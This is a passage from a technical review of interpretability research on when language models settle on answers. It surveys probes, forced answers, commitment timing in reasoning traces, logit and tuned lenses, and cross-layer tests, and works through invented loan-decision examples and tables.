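Adding the corrections separately gives nearly the right belief. If the process emits the same token several times in a row, the probability of the state that favours it is:

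| Repetitions | Sum of separate corrections | Full Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The sum overshoots because it doesn't account for what the earlier tokens have already established. After attention, the rest of the layer moves the sum towards the correct belief, using a small network that processes each token separately. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the states after attention when the tokens were moderately informative, and less well otherwise.

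If the process tends to leave its current state, a token's influence should alternate between positive and negative with distance. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a network with one head performed worse, and a network with two heads used one for positive influence and the other for negative.

A probe trained at every token of such a network would show a belief that changes with each new piece of evidence, just as in running accumulation. But changing the belief at one token would not affect the belief at the next, because the next belief is computed without it. Dai and Fan's transplant is therefore better evidence that a total passes from item to item than any readout could be.

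Even there, a model cannot pass a total along strictly item by item through a long sequence. An attention head can read only what the layers below it have computed, so each step from one token to the next uses up a layer. A chain of several hundred updates would need several hundred layers. Models that count that far without writing out intermediate results must do some of the work in parallel, for example by using attention to read a total from many items back.

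### Questions, names and training

The tasks differ in several ways that could explain the different results:

| Task | When the model learns what to track | What the text contains | Evidence of a running quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | After all the changes | The name of every object | Linear probes found none |
| Letter counting | Before the first letter | Each letter, with a numbered step | Nobody probed for one |
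| Identical items | Before the first item | Nothing that tells one item from another | Edits changed the answer in three of six models |
| Hidden Markov process | During training | Tokens, but not the hidden states | Beliefs readable at every token |

When the question comes after the text, the model has to track all seven boxes even though it will need only one. If the question comes first, the model can ignore the other six. An experiment could test whether this matters by naming the queried box at the start of half the texts and probing for its contents after each change. In the loan example, the instruction to accept or reject the applicant could come before or after the page. If a probe on the tokens after the repayment sentence finds a combined verdict only when the instruction comes first, then the order of the prompt determines whether the model accumulates evidence as it reads or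 pools it late. An early question doesn't guarantee good answers, however, since the models in the letter-counting study knew their targets from the start and still made mistakes.

A model can answer a box question by finding and copying names from the text instead of tracking state, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this removes the need to update a state. A run of identical letters gives the model less to retrieve, because no token in it gives the total or marks an item's place.

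This difference may also explain why written reasoning helped in one counting study but not the other. Xue and colleagues labelled each letter with its step number, which lets a model keep its place while it recounts. Dai and Fan's identical items have no such labels, and written reasoning did not change the median breaking point across 77 models. On a task with named objects that swap places, reasoning improved performance in 12 of 13 models, and the median model could follow histories 4.6 times as long.

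Training probably matters too. The small transformers were trained to predict every next token of a hidden Markov process, so an accurate belief reduced their loss at every position. In ordinary text, tracking the contents of seven boxes halfway through a story rarely helps a model predict the next token, but keeping a count sometimes does. Xue and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which found that a production language model keeps a running count of characters to predict where lines break.

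Training could explain the bias towards recent letters. Giving less weight to old tokens is correct when the state of the process that produces them keeps changing. If recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one, a model may apply the same weighting to a task where every letter should count equally. No experiment has tested this explanation, but feedback within a conversation did not remove the bias. Xue and colleagues had the models play ten games in a row and told them after each game whether they had been right. By the last three games, the models gave the final letter more weight than before, and they had become more confident while assigning a lower probability to the correct answer.

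## When a reasoning model settles on its answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought, or trace, is also a sequence of tokens, so early, late and cumulative probes can run along it as they do along a prompt. The loan model has read both records before it starts writing its reasoning, so anything new in the trace, unlike in the prompt, comes from the model itself. Once it has written "the missed payments outweigh the steady job", every later token can attend to that sentence just as it can to the application.

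Training can make a model's written reasoning more useful even when probes find little change inside the model. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on addition problems. Each version also answered problems using reasoning written by another version. All three were more accurate with the final version's reasoning, and they did about equally well when given the same text. Yet probes recovered the carried digits from the internal states of the first and last versions with similar accuracy.

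### Four ways to date an answer

Researchers have at least four ways to measure when a model settles on its answer. One is to train a probe to predict the final answer from the hidden states at each point in the reasoning trace.

Another method is to make the model answer before it finishes reasoning. The researcher cuts the trace off after a sentence, marks the reasoning as finished and adds words such as "Therefore, the final answer is".

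A researcher can also leave the trace unchanged and calculate, at each token, the probability the model assigns to each answer on a fixed list. Finally, the answer onset is the first token at which a simple text-matching program can identify the answer.

Here is an invented trace in which the four disagree. The loan model rejects an applicant with a steady job and missed payments, and the numbers give the probability of N:

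| After the model has written | Probe | Forced answer | Allowed answers | Visible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | – |
| 1. "She has had the same job for ten years." | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | – |
| 2. "So far, Y looks reasonable." | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | – |
| 3. "But she has missed three payments." | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 | – |
| 4. "All three were this year." | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.70 | – |
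| 5. "That outweighs a steady job." | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | – |
| 6. "Answer: N" | – | – | – | N |

If the decision counts as made once a probability reaches 0.88 and stays there, it comes at sentence 3 when measured with the probe and at sentence 5 when measured with the allowed answers. The forced answer makes its largest jump at sentence 4, and the answer becomes visible at sentence 6.

Each date has a different weakness. By sentence 3 the trace contains both cues, so the probe may be combining them before the model does. Forcing an answer puts the model in a situation it would not otherwise be in. The probability of the allowed answers depends on which wordings are on the list. Even the date of the visible answer depends on the matching program, since one that accepted any Y or N would find a Y at sentence 2.

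### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of a trace. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on two sets of maths problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

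$$i^* = \arg\max_{i} \; (p_i - p_{i-1})$$

(The main text defines $p_i$ as the probability of the most likely first token, while an appendix uses the first token of the eventual answer. The two agree once the model has settled.)

Every trace has a largest increase, so the boundary means little unless that increase is much larger than the others. In 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the halfway point between its values with no reasoning and with the full trace. The models kept writing words like "wait" and "but" about as often as before, even though the forced answer hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning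 it has little or no effect on the answer.

The analysis includes only traces for problems that the model answered wrongly without reasoning and where the full trace raised its confidence by at least 0.5. This selection suits a study of what reasoning contributes, but it excludes the problems where the model is most likely to have an answer before it starts writing.

A sharp rise in probability also doesn't rule out steady accumulation. Suppose the eventual answer starts with log-odds of −6 against all other answers combined, and every sentence adds 4:

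| Sentences written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |

Each sentence adds the same amount of evidence, but the second raises the probability 6.5 times as much as either of the others. Plotting log-odds instead of probabilities would make steady accumulation easier to see.

### Changing the numbers in a trace

To test whether the text before the boundary matters more, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to 5 in either direction. They either changed the text up to the boundary and removed the rest, or kept the whole trace and changed only the text after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer:

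| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because the second condition leaves the model an intact derivation to use. Even so, changing half the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text has some effect.

Some of these changes may also have altered the answer itself. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) studied school maths solutions that end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points when that line was missing. When correct working ended with a wrong answer line, the model gave that wrong answer on 63% of problems. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 1%, so the problem may be much smaller in large models.

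If the boundary sentence states the result, changing its numbers can change the answer without damaging any calculation the model still needs. Removing explicit answers from both parts of the trace would make the test more convincing.

### When early answers are mostly wrong

Garcia also forced early answers from two Qwen models on 200 school maths problems each, and found almost no correct answers near the start:

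| Model | No reasoning | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

When forced to answer after the first step, each model was correct on under 5% of the problems it eventually got right. Garcia concludes that the models work towards their answers as they write.

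This conflicts less with the commitment boundary than it seems to. Garcia counts a commitment as early only if it comes right after the first step, so a boundary halfway through the trace would not qualify. The percentages are also averages over problems, so they can rise gradually even if each trace changes abruptly. Garcia uses smaller and older models than Scalena and colleagues, and measures how often the answer is correct, whereas Scalena and colleagues check whether the model has reached its own final answer, right or wrong.

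Forced answers can also be wrong because the model has not finished working. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, cut traces after 10% of their length and compared forced answers with free continuations, in which the model continues reasoning. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, at least six of eight continuations reached the correct answer on 70% of maths problems, but the forced answer was correct on 34%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 92% and 22%.

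One problem was to find the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$, where $f(x) = 2^x$. The answer is 256, and all eight continuations reached it. The forced answer was 4, the intermediate value $f(f(1))$.

The continuations include all the reasoning the model does after the cut, so they don't support Wang and Zhu's subtitle, which says that models know the answer before they can say it. A model that usually solves a problem will usually solve it from 10% of a trace, whether or not it has chosen an answer by then. The success rates were close to the models' ordinary accuracy, which was 82% for Qwen3-32B and 96% for GPT-OSS-120B. Continuations from the question alone would be the most useful comparison, but the study's first checkpoint is at 10%.

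The continuations provide evidence that later text can matter. For Qwen3-32B, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell from 81% halfway through the trace to 68% when 90% of the way through. Some late reasoning apparently led the model away from a correct answer it could have reached earlier.

### Commitment time and lead

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoided forcing an answer. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct questions with two possible answers, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it fill in a short template that ended with a verdict. At each token $t$ they computed

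$$\delta_t = \log P_t(\text{yes}) - \log P_t(\text{no})$$

where $P_t(\text{yes})$ is the probability that the model would continue with one of the listed ways of writing "yes". This is a decision score for answers that can take several tokens.

The commitment time is the first token before the answer onset that meets three conditions. The score must favour the answer the model eventually gives, its size must be at least 2 (a probability of 88%), and it must not switch sides again before the onset. The lead is the number of tokens in between:

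$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{onset}} - t_{\text{commit}}$$

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with stricter templates that guaranteed readable answers in every condition. The mean leads, in tokens, were:

| Question | Main run | Stricter run |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same question, reworded prompt | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same question, different answer words | 17.2 | 4.2 |
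| Is one sum larger than another? | 31.1 | 13.7 |

This kind of lead can arise even if the model has already written its conclusion. In the main template for even sums, the line before the verdict states whether the total is even or odd, which settles the question, but the matching program registers an answer only at "yes" or "no". If the stricter templates kept this line, a lead of three to five tokens could be little more than the distance from the word "even" to the verdict.

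The score also changed sides often, about four times per trace in the basic version of the even-sum task. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple live rule that stopped once the score had reached 2 and had favoured the same answer for three tokens. The rule predicted the eventual answer 51–52% of the time on even sums, no better than chance, but 95% of the time on comparisons of two sums.

The arithmetic may explain the difference. Whether a sum is even depends on every number, so knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict the result. In a comparison, one large number already makes an answer more likely. A model that accumulates evidence could therefore steadily favor one answer on comparisons, yet keep switching answers when judging whether a sum is even.

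Calculating the commitment time requires the rest of the trace, so it cannot serve directly as a stopping rule. The commitment time also does not depend on whether the answer is correct. In the comparison task, the model answered 10 of 64 questions wrongly, and in 8 of these it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before giving it.

### An answer about to be mentioned

A probe that predicts the final answer may succeed only because the model is about to write that answer. Just before a model writes a name, its state must contain the information needed to produce it. If that name is also the final answer, a probe can detect the next word and appear to have found a decision.

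Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two signals with puzzles in which the model must choose among several named candidates. Every candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning and solved 98.7% of the puzzles. Sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, a final-answer probe was at chance (18%). The probe's accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before the name and 86% one token before it, then dropped to 39% two tokens after it.

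The main test used places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. Han and colleagues trained two probes of the same design on the model's state at the token just before the wrong name, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer. Because the two labels always differed at these places, information about the next candidate could not be mistaken for information about the final answer.

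The probes also needed different baselines. With $K$ candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds $1/K$ of the time. The next mention is never the right answer here, so a probe that had learnt only to exclude the right answer would succeed $1/(K-1)$ of the time. The emission gap compares the two probes after subtracting these baselines:

$$\text{gap} = \left[\text{Acc}(\text{next}) - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(\text{final}) - \tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

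The results, with the average baselines in brackets, were:

| Model and task | Next mention | Final answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, candidate puzzles | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, candidate puzzles | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordering puzzles | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.51 |

The ordering puzzles come from a public benchmark and offer weaker evidence. Only 61 of them had a suitable place before the right answer appeared, so Han and colleagues also used places after it.

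To test the final-answer probe's sensitivity, they added an artificial signal for the right answer to Qwen's states. The probe's accuracy was 22.1% on the unaltered states, 24.9% with the signal at a thirtieth of full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 97.5% at full strength. Any natural signal of the same form must therefore have been very weak. The model could still have encoded its answer in another form, or it may not yet have solved the puzzle at many of these places.

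### The opposite result on multiple-choice questions

Han and colleagues then found the reverse in Qwen3-8B. The model answered multiple-choice questions in thinking mode, and the probes used attention to read the whole trace up to each point. They tested the probes at every point where the next option letter the model would mention differed from its final choice. At layer 22, the next-mention probe beat its baseline by 23 percentage points, and the final-answer probe beat its own by 63.

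The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 40 points even before the model had mentioned any option, so it was not simply copying letters from the trace. It also tracked the model's choice rather than the correct answer. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%.

But the final answer is easier to predict because it stays the same throughout a trace, while the next mention keeps changing. Someone who knew the best single letter to guess for each question would still predict only 58% of the next mentions. The 40-point difference between the probes therefore does not measure how much information the states contain about each target. The attention probe may also work out the answer itself before the model has settled on one.

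The two sets of experiments differ in model, task, places tested and probe, and any of these could explain the reversal. The model seems the least likely explanation. When Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B the multiple-choice questions, the final-answer probe did better there too, by 36 points at layer 19. On the 415 questions shared by both models, the gap between the probes differed by less than one point from one model to the other. This comparison is exploratory, because some of the smaller model's probes had failed an initial training check and the researchers wrote new rules after seeing the failure.

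Han and colleagues also tried to run the attention probe on the candidate puzzles, but that comparison is missing because the next-mention probes did not train reliably. They treat the training failure as a problem with the method, not as evidence that the information was absent.

In another experiment on the puzzles, the researchers replaced the state just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random place in the trace. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. The replacement apparently changed which candidate the model mentioned without changing its final answer, although the researchers had not decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect.

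### Accumulation, early decision and revision

A next-mention probe would give the same result whether a model is gathering evidence, has already decided or is about to change its mind. Suppose the final answer is A, but the model mentions B on the way. The strength of each answer, measured in log-odds, separates the three cases better:

| Pattern | Before any reasoning | Just before the model mentions B | At the end of the reasoning |
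|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | No clear favourite | A slightly ahead | A far ahead |
| Early decision | A far ahead | A far ahead | A far ahead |
| Revised candidate | No clear favourite | B far ahead | A far ahead |

To show accumulation, a researcher needs to find gradual changes within individual traces, not just in the average over many traces. Garcia also gave a model longer and longer parts of a correct solution and forced it to answer after each one. The share of correct answers rose from 5% after one step to 27%, 53% and 77% after two, three and four. Each step therefore added useful information on average, but the model's preference may not have grown gradually on any one problem.

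If a model decides on its answer early, a probe should be able to detect that answer before the model starts to reason. Han and colleagues tested a probe at the end of multiple-choice prompts, and it identified the eventual option 26.6% of the time, with chance at 25%. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe was right 29% of the time a quarter of the way through the trace and 92% of the time at the end, compared with a baseline of 27%. That probe received only the latest 64 tokens, so it could have missed earlier signs of a decision.

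There is better evidence for revision. In many of gpt-oss-20b's maths traces, Scalena and colleagues found a confident forced answer that differed from the final one, which they call a mid-guess. Traces with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as the others (688 tokens compared with 306). Different traces of the same problem often shared mid-guesses.

Some of these mid-guesses may be intermediate results rather than candidate answers that the model dropped. If Qwen3-32B gives 4 when forced to answer early and 256 at the end, it may never have treated 4 as the answer. Intermediate results would also recur across traces, because different solutions to a problem often share steps. Before counting a mid-guess as a revised candidate, the researcher should check that the model also tends to give it without a forced ending, for instance at the end of several free continuations.

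Even a steady rise in a single trace would not show whether the model carries a verdict forward from sentence to sentence or works it out again each time from the relevant sentences. Transplanting states, as Dai and Fan did for counts, could help tell these apart if the donor states came from a trace that leans towards the other answer.

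## Whether the decision builds up across layers

A model that answers in a single token has no written reasoning to draw on, so any build-up at that token must happen across the layers. In the loan model, the decision score at the last token is roughly the sum of contributions from all the layers. The simplest way to follow the decision is to plot the running total after each layer.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

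The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this by applying the model's final rescaling and output map to an intermediate state, as if the remaining layers added nothing. For the loan decision, the reading after layer $l$ is

$$D_l \approx d \cdot x_{0,T} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} d \cdot u_{k,T}$$

The step from $D_{l-1}$ to $D_l$ is therefore roughly what layer $l$ adds in the direction that separates Y from N, though not exactly, because the rescaling changes from layer to layer. If layer 10 combined the two records and stored the verdict along some other direction, and layer 25 then moved it to the output direction, the logit lens would not show the verdict before layer 25.

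The logit lens hardly works in some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open language model, before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of two other models, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

Their alternative, the tuned lens, first learns a correction for each layer:

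$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l x + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ translates the layer's code into the one the output map uses, and $b_l$ approximates what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained $A_l$ and $b_l$ on ordinary text to make the lens match the model's final output as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's own output and not the correct next word, learning things that the model does not use would do little to improve the match.

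The logit lens measures how close a state is to being ready for output, while the tuned lens measures how well a linear correction can predict the output from that state. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens for their family puzzles because they wanted to know what could already be read from the state, not what it would become after further processing. Like any linear probe, the tuned lens can also add up employment and repayment records that the network has stored separately, before the network itself combines them. A lens trained on ordinary text probably won't learn to combine them, but one trained on loan applications might.

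### Why a logit-lens curve is not a changing belief

Belrose and colleagues warn against reading a logit-lens curve as a belief that the model updates as evidence comes in, because the logit lens is biased. Suppose the loan model's final probability of Y averages 50% over all applications, but the logit lens at layer 12 gives an average of 20%. Anyone who knows these averages can predict that the reading will rise by 30 percentage points on average, without looking at a single application. A rational belief doesn't change in a predictable direction, since it should already account for any foreseeable change.

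To measure the bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's predicted probability over a large body of text and compared the averages at each layer with those at the last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the difference was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

The tuned lens had much less bias, which removes this objection. But its curve still may not track the network's beliefs, because its reading, like any linear probe's score, can improve without new evidence reaching the last token.

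### Testing a probe at other layers

Researchers can also check for a change of form by training a probe at one layer and testing it, unchanged, at every other layer. The method comes from brain imaging, where it is known as temporal generalisation. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, credit it to King and Dehaene (2014). In the example Grootswagers and colleagues give, 20 people looked at pictures of animate and inanimate things while 160 sensors recorded magnetic fields around the head. Ordinary decoding trains a new classifier for each moment after the picture appears. Temporal generalisation also tests each classifier on recordings from all the other moments, which shows whether the brain keeps using the same pattern of activity.

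For a network, layers can take the place of moments. The invented results below are for a probe that detects missed payments at the loan model's last token. Each cell lists the probe's accuracy (in %) at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32, in that order, and guessing would give 50:

| Trained at | Stable code | Chain of changing codes | Signal that returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90, 65, 50, 50 | 90, 50, 50, 90 |
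| Layer 16 | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 65, 90, 65, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Layer 24 | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 50, 65, 90, 65 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Layer 32 | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 50, 50, 65, 90 | 90, 50, 50, 90 |

With a stable code, a probe trained at any layer works at all the others. In a chain, each layer passes the information on in a slightly different form, so a probe works only at the layer it was trained on and, less well, at neighbouring layers. A signal returns if some layer cancels it at the last token and an attention head in a later layer copies it there again from the repayment sentence.

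A stable code is weaker evidence of active maintenance in a transformer than in a brain. Neurons have to stay active for a pattern to last, whereas the residual stream carries a signal from layer to layer by default. A probe trained at layer 8 might still work at layer 32 even if no layer in between had changed the signal. The researcher should also test on applications that were not used to train any probe, since the network's states for one application are nearly identical at neighbouring layers.

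A probe can fail at another layer even though the information is still there. In the chain, a probe trained at layer 8 is at chance at layer 24, but one trained at layer 24 reaches 90% accuracy. The direction that encodes the information may even be the same at both layers. Suppose the probe from layer 8 classifies an application as having missed payments whenever its score exceeds 1, and a later layer adds 5 to every score. All scores now exceed 1 and accuracy drops to chance, although the two groups are as far apart as before. AUC would reveal this separation because it depends only on how the applications rank by score. An accuracy of 10% would also show that the signal is still there, but with its sign reversed, since the probe could not otherwise be wrong so consistently.

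Belrose and colleagues built such a matrix for Pythia 12B. They ran each layer's tuned lens on the other layers and measured how much its prediction loss increased. The increases were mostly small, especially between neighbouring layers, and tended to be larger when the statistics of the two layers' states were less similar (rank correlation of −0.78 between the increase and the similarity). In this model, two dimensions of the residual stream take extreme values from about layer 5 onwards. The matrix was lopsided, in that lenses trained on layers with these extremes did worse on layers without them than the other way round.

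### A network that reads tables

In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) applied the same test to six transformers that work on tables instead of text. These models receive rows with known labels, such as past loans and their outcomes, and predict the label of a new row. On 49 classification tasks, the researchers trained a logistic regression at each layer to predict the correct label from the new rows' states, then tested it at all layers. Probes from early layers generalised better to later layers than probes from later layers did to early ones.

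Rezaei Balef and colleagues conclude that each layer keeps the earlier features and adds new ones. That would produce this asymmetry, because a late probe may depend on features that the early layers lack. But the Pythia matrix was lopsided in the same direction, apparently because of a couple of extreme dimensions. Rescaling the states at each layer to the same mean and spread before training the probes could separate the two explanations.

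Their other measurements conflict on how the answer develops. The distance between the two classes grew fairly steadily with depth. The model's own output map gave poor predictions when applied to early layers, and these improved in sudden jumps at later ones. When they trained a separate output map for each layer, the predictions also improved abruptly, but were already good in the early layers. A researcher who had only one of these curves could conclude that the decision forms gradually, late or early, depending on the curve.

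A model that applies a single layer repeatedly performed about as well as a six-layer model with five times as many parameters. So repeated refinement by the same operation is enough for these tasks, though the six-layer model may work differently.

### Permutations combined in doubling steps

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) shows the clearest build-up across layers, in models trained to track the order of objects as they are rearranged. Each input is a sequence of up to 100 permutations of three or five objects, and the model has to give the current order after each one. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers.

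If each layer applied one more permutation, the model would get through only 13 of them. But permutations can be grouped: applying $a_0$, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ in turn has the same effect as combining the first two, combining the last two, and then combining the results. If every layer joins neighbouring groups, the number of permutations covered doubles each time:

| Layers used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
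|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Doubling | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the current order from each layer. Accuracy across all positions in the sequence rose roughly exponentially with depth, and deeper layers solved exponentially longer sequences, as expected from the doubling algorithm. They note that the algorithm would have to produce this pattern, but that the pattern does not prove the network uses the algorithm.

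The probe curve can mislead in two ways here. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy rises smoothly, although any one sequence becomes solvable at a particular layer. And for a sequence of 100 permutations, a probe for the final order should detect almost nothing through the first six layers, even though the network is already combining permutations. After three layers, the state at the last token would hold the combined effect of the last eight permutations, which doesn't determine the final order without the first 92. A probe trained on that combined effect could detect the progress. So when a probe is trained to predict the final answer, its accuracy can stay flat and then jump even if the network computes that answer gradually through intermediate results.

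Some of the models learned a second method. Any permutation can be built from swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Three objects have six possible orders, and knowing the parity rules out three of them. In these models, attention heads in the early layers attended to the odd permutations, and a probe could read the parity at much earlier layers than the full order. The models computed the rest of the answer separately, by something like doubling.

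This comes close to what the earlier sections call additive routes. In the late layers of the three-object models, the representations of parity and the remaining information were orthogonal, so a linear output map could add their contributions. The two could also fail separately. As sequences grew beyond the training length, these models began to get the order wrong while still getting the parity right. In models without the parity shortcut, both failed at the same length. Training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce either method, so the same architecture trained on the same task doesn't always give the same curves.

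All of these models had been trained only on this task. When Tang and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-70B for the past contents of a box, they found no such progression across layers.

### Answers that appear before the intermediate steps

Questions that take several steps offer another way to test whether a model works in order across its layers. To name the capital of the country where the author of *Misery* was born, a model could first find Stephen King, then the United States, then Washington. If it takes these steps in successive layers, a probe should be able to read the intermediate names in earlier layers than the answer.

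In *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues looked for these names in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B. Their tool, Patchscopes, copies an internal state into a placeholder in a different prompt and checks which names the model then writes. They looked for intermediate names at the last token of the question's subject (*Misery* in the example) and for the answer at the last token of the question. The table gives the average earliest layer at which each appeared, on questions the models answered correctly and before any filtering of the output:

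| Hops | Llama: first intermediate name | Llama: answer | GPT-J: first intermediate name | GPT-J: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On four-hop questions in Llama, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the first intermediate name it should depend on. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and report that it becomes more common with more hops. GPT-J supports the claim less well, because its answers appeared at later layers than the first intermediate name for every number of hops, although its four-hop averages come from only 42 questions.

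They argue that the model retrieves many loosely related facts in its early layers and that deeper attention layers then select the relevant ones. The inversion is good evidence against the view that the layers work through the hops strictly in order, but it may not show that the model has reached its answer by layer 4. The measure records the first layer where the name is decoded, so a chance success in an early layer lowers the average even if the name then disappears. Patchscopes also runs the copied state through further layers of the model, which can add facts that the copied state didn't contain.

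The early signal could also be a guess. A question that ends by asking for a capital or a continent suggests a few common answers, whatever its subject. Llama answered 275 of the 840 four-hop questions correctly, and GPT-J 42 of 680, and these may be mostly the questions where such a guess succeeds. Replacing the subject with an unrelated one would test this. If Washington still appeared at layer 4 when the subject was a Japanese novel, the early signal would be a guess from the wording.

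### Layers at which the answer settles

Two other 2026 studies found that answers become readable suddenly, about halfway through the network or later. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four small models multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to rank the option letters at each layer. Their decision layer is the one where the model's eventual choice makes its largest jump up the ranking, averaged over 100 questions. It was layer 25 of 36 in a Qwen model, 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20 of 32 in a Mistral model and 32 of 40 in IBM's Granite. The decision layer was later in two models on the hardest of the four question sets, at layer 23 in Llama and 33 in Granite.

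At the jump in Qwen, the average rank of the eventual answer on a set of common-sense questions went from 2.42, about what random order would give, to 1.01, so the model must have settled on its answer to nearly every question by that layer. Accuracy was 26% before that layer and 87% afterwards. In Llama, accuracy on the same set rose from 24% to 63% and ended at 80%, so the later layers still mattered.

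The regularity is a reason to doubt that Qwen decides at layer 25. If its reasoning ended there, harder questions should need more layers, yet the layer was the same for all four sets. It also stayed the same after fine-tuning and with three or five options instead of four. A fixed step that turns a chosen option into its letter would explain all of this. Changing the labels supports that explanation. On one set of questions, Qwen's accuracy was 70% after layer 25 and 72% at the end when the options had letters, but 57% after layer 25 and 77% at the end when they had Roman numerals. A 2026 study by Wong and colleagues also found that models choose an option by its content before linking it to a letter.

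Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, did not use the output map. Four models answered 2,256 factual questions, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?", with only 62 possible answers in total. For each layer, Rana averaged the last-token states of the questions to which a model gave the same answer. He then checked whether the state for each new question was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest average matched the model's answer for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15, and the share later peaked at 94%. The other models showed similar jumps 62% to 71% of the way through their layers.

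The jump does not depend on the output directions of the answer words. When Rana removed these directions from the states, the averages still identified 94% of Llama's answers near the end of the network. The model also seems to use this part of the state. Shifting it from the wrong answer's average to the right answer's almost never corrected the answer when the shift was made before the jump, but corrected 83% to 97% of wrong answers when it was made near the end.

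A sudden change at the last token may still be the arrival of an answer the network worked out elsewhere. Several layers can gradually retrieve a person's country at the token where the name ends, and attention heads can then fetch it from there. Rana suggests that the answer reaches the last token only at the jump, but did not test this. After the jump, the states kept moving closer to their answer's average for about ten more layers. The jump was 7 to 19 percentage points for sports, the only answers that were not names, and 41 to 52 for the other kinds of answer.

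Rana's results from layer 15 and the Patchscopes results from layer 4 come from closely related Llama models with 32 layers each. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Rana's measure how often the answer can be identified at a given layer, while the Patchscopes results measure how early it first appears.

### How much of their depth models use

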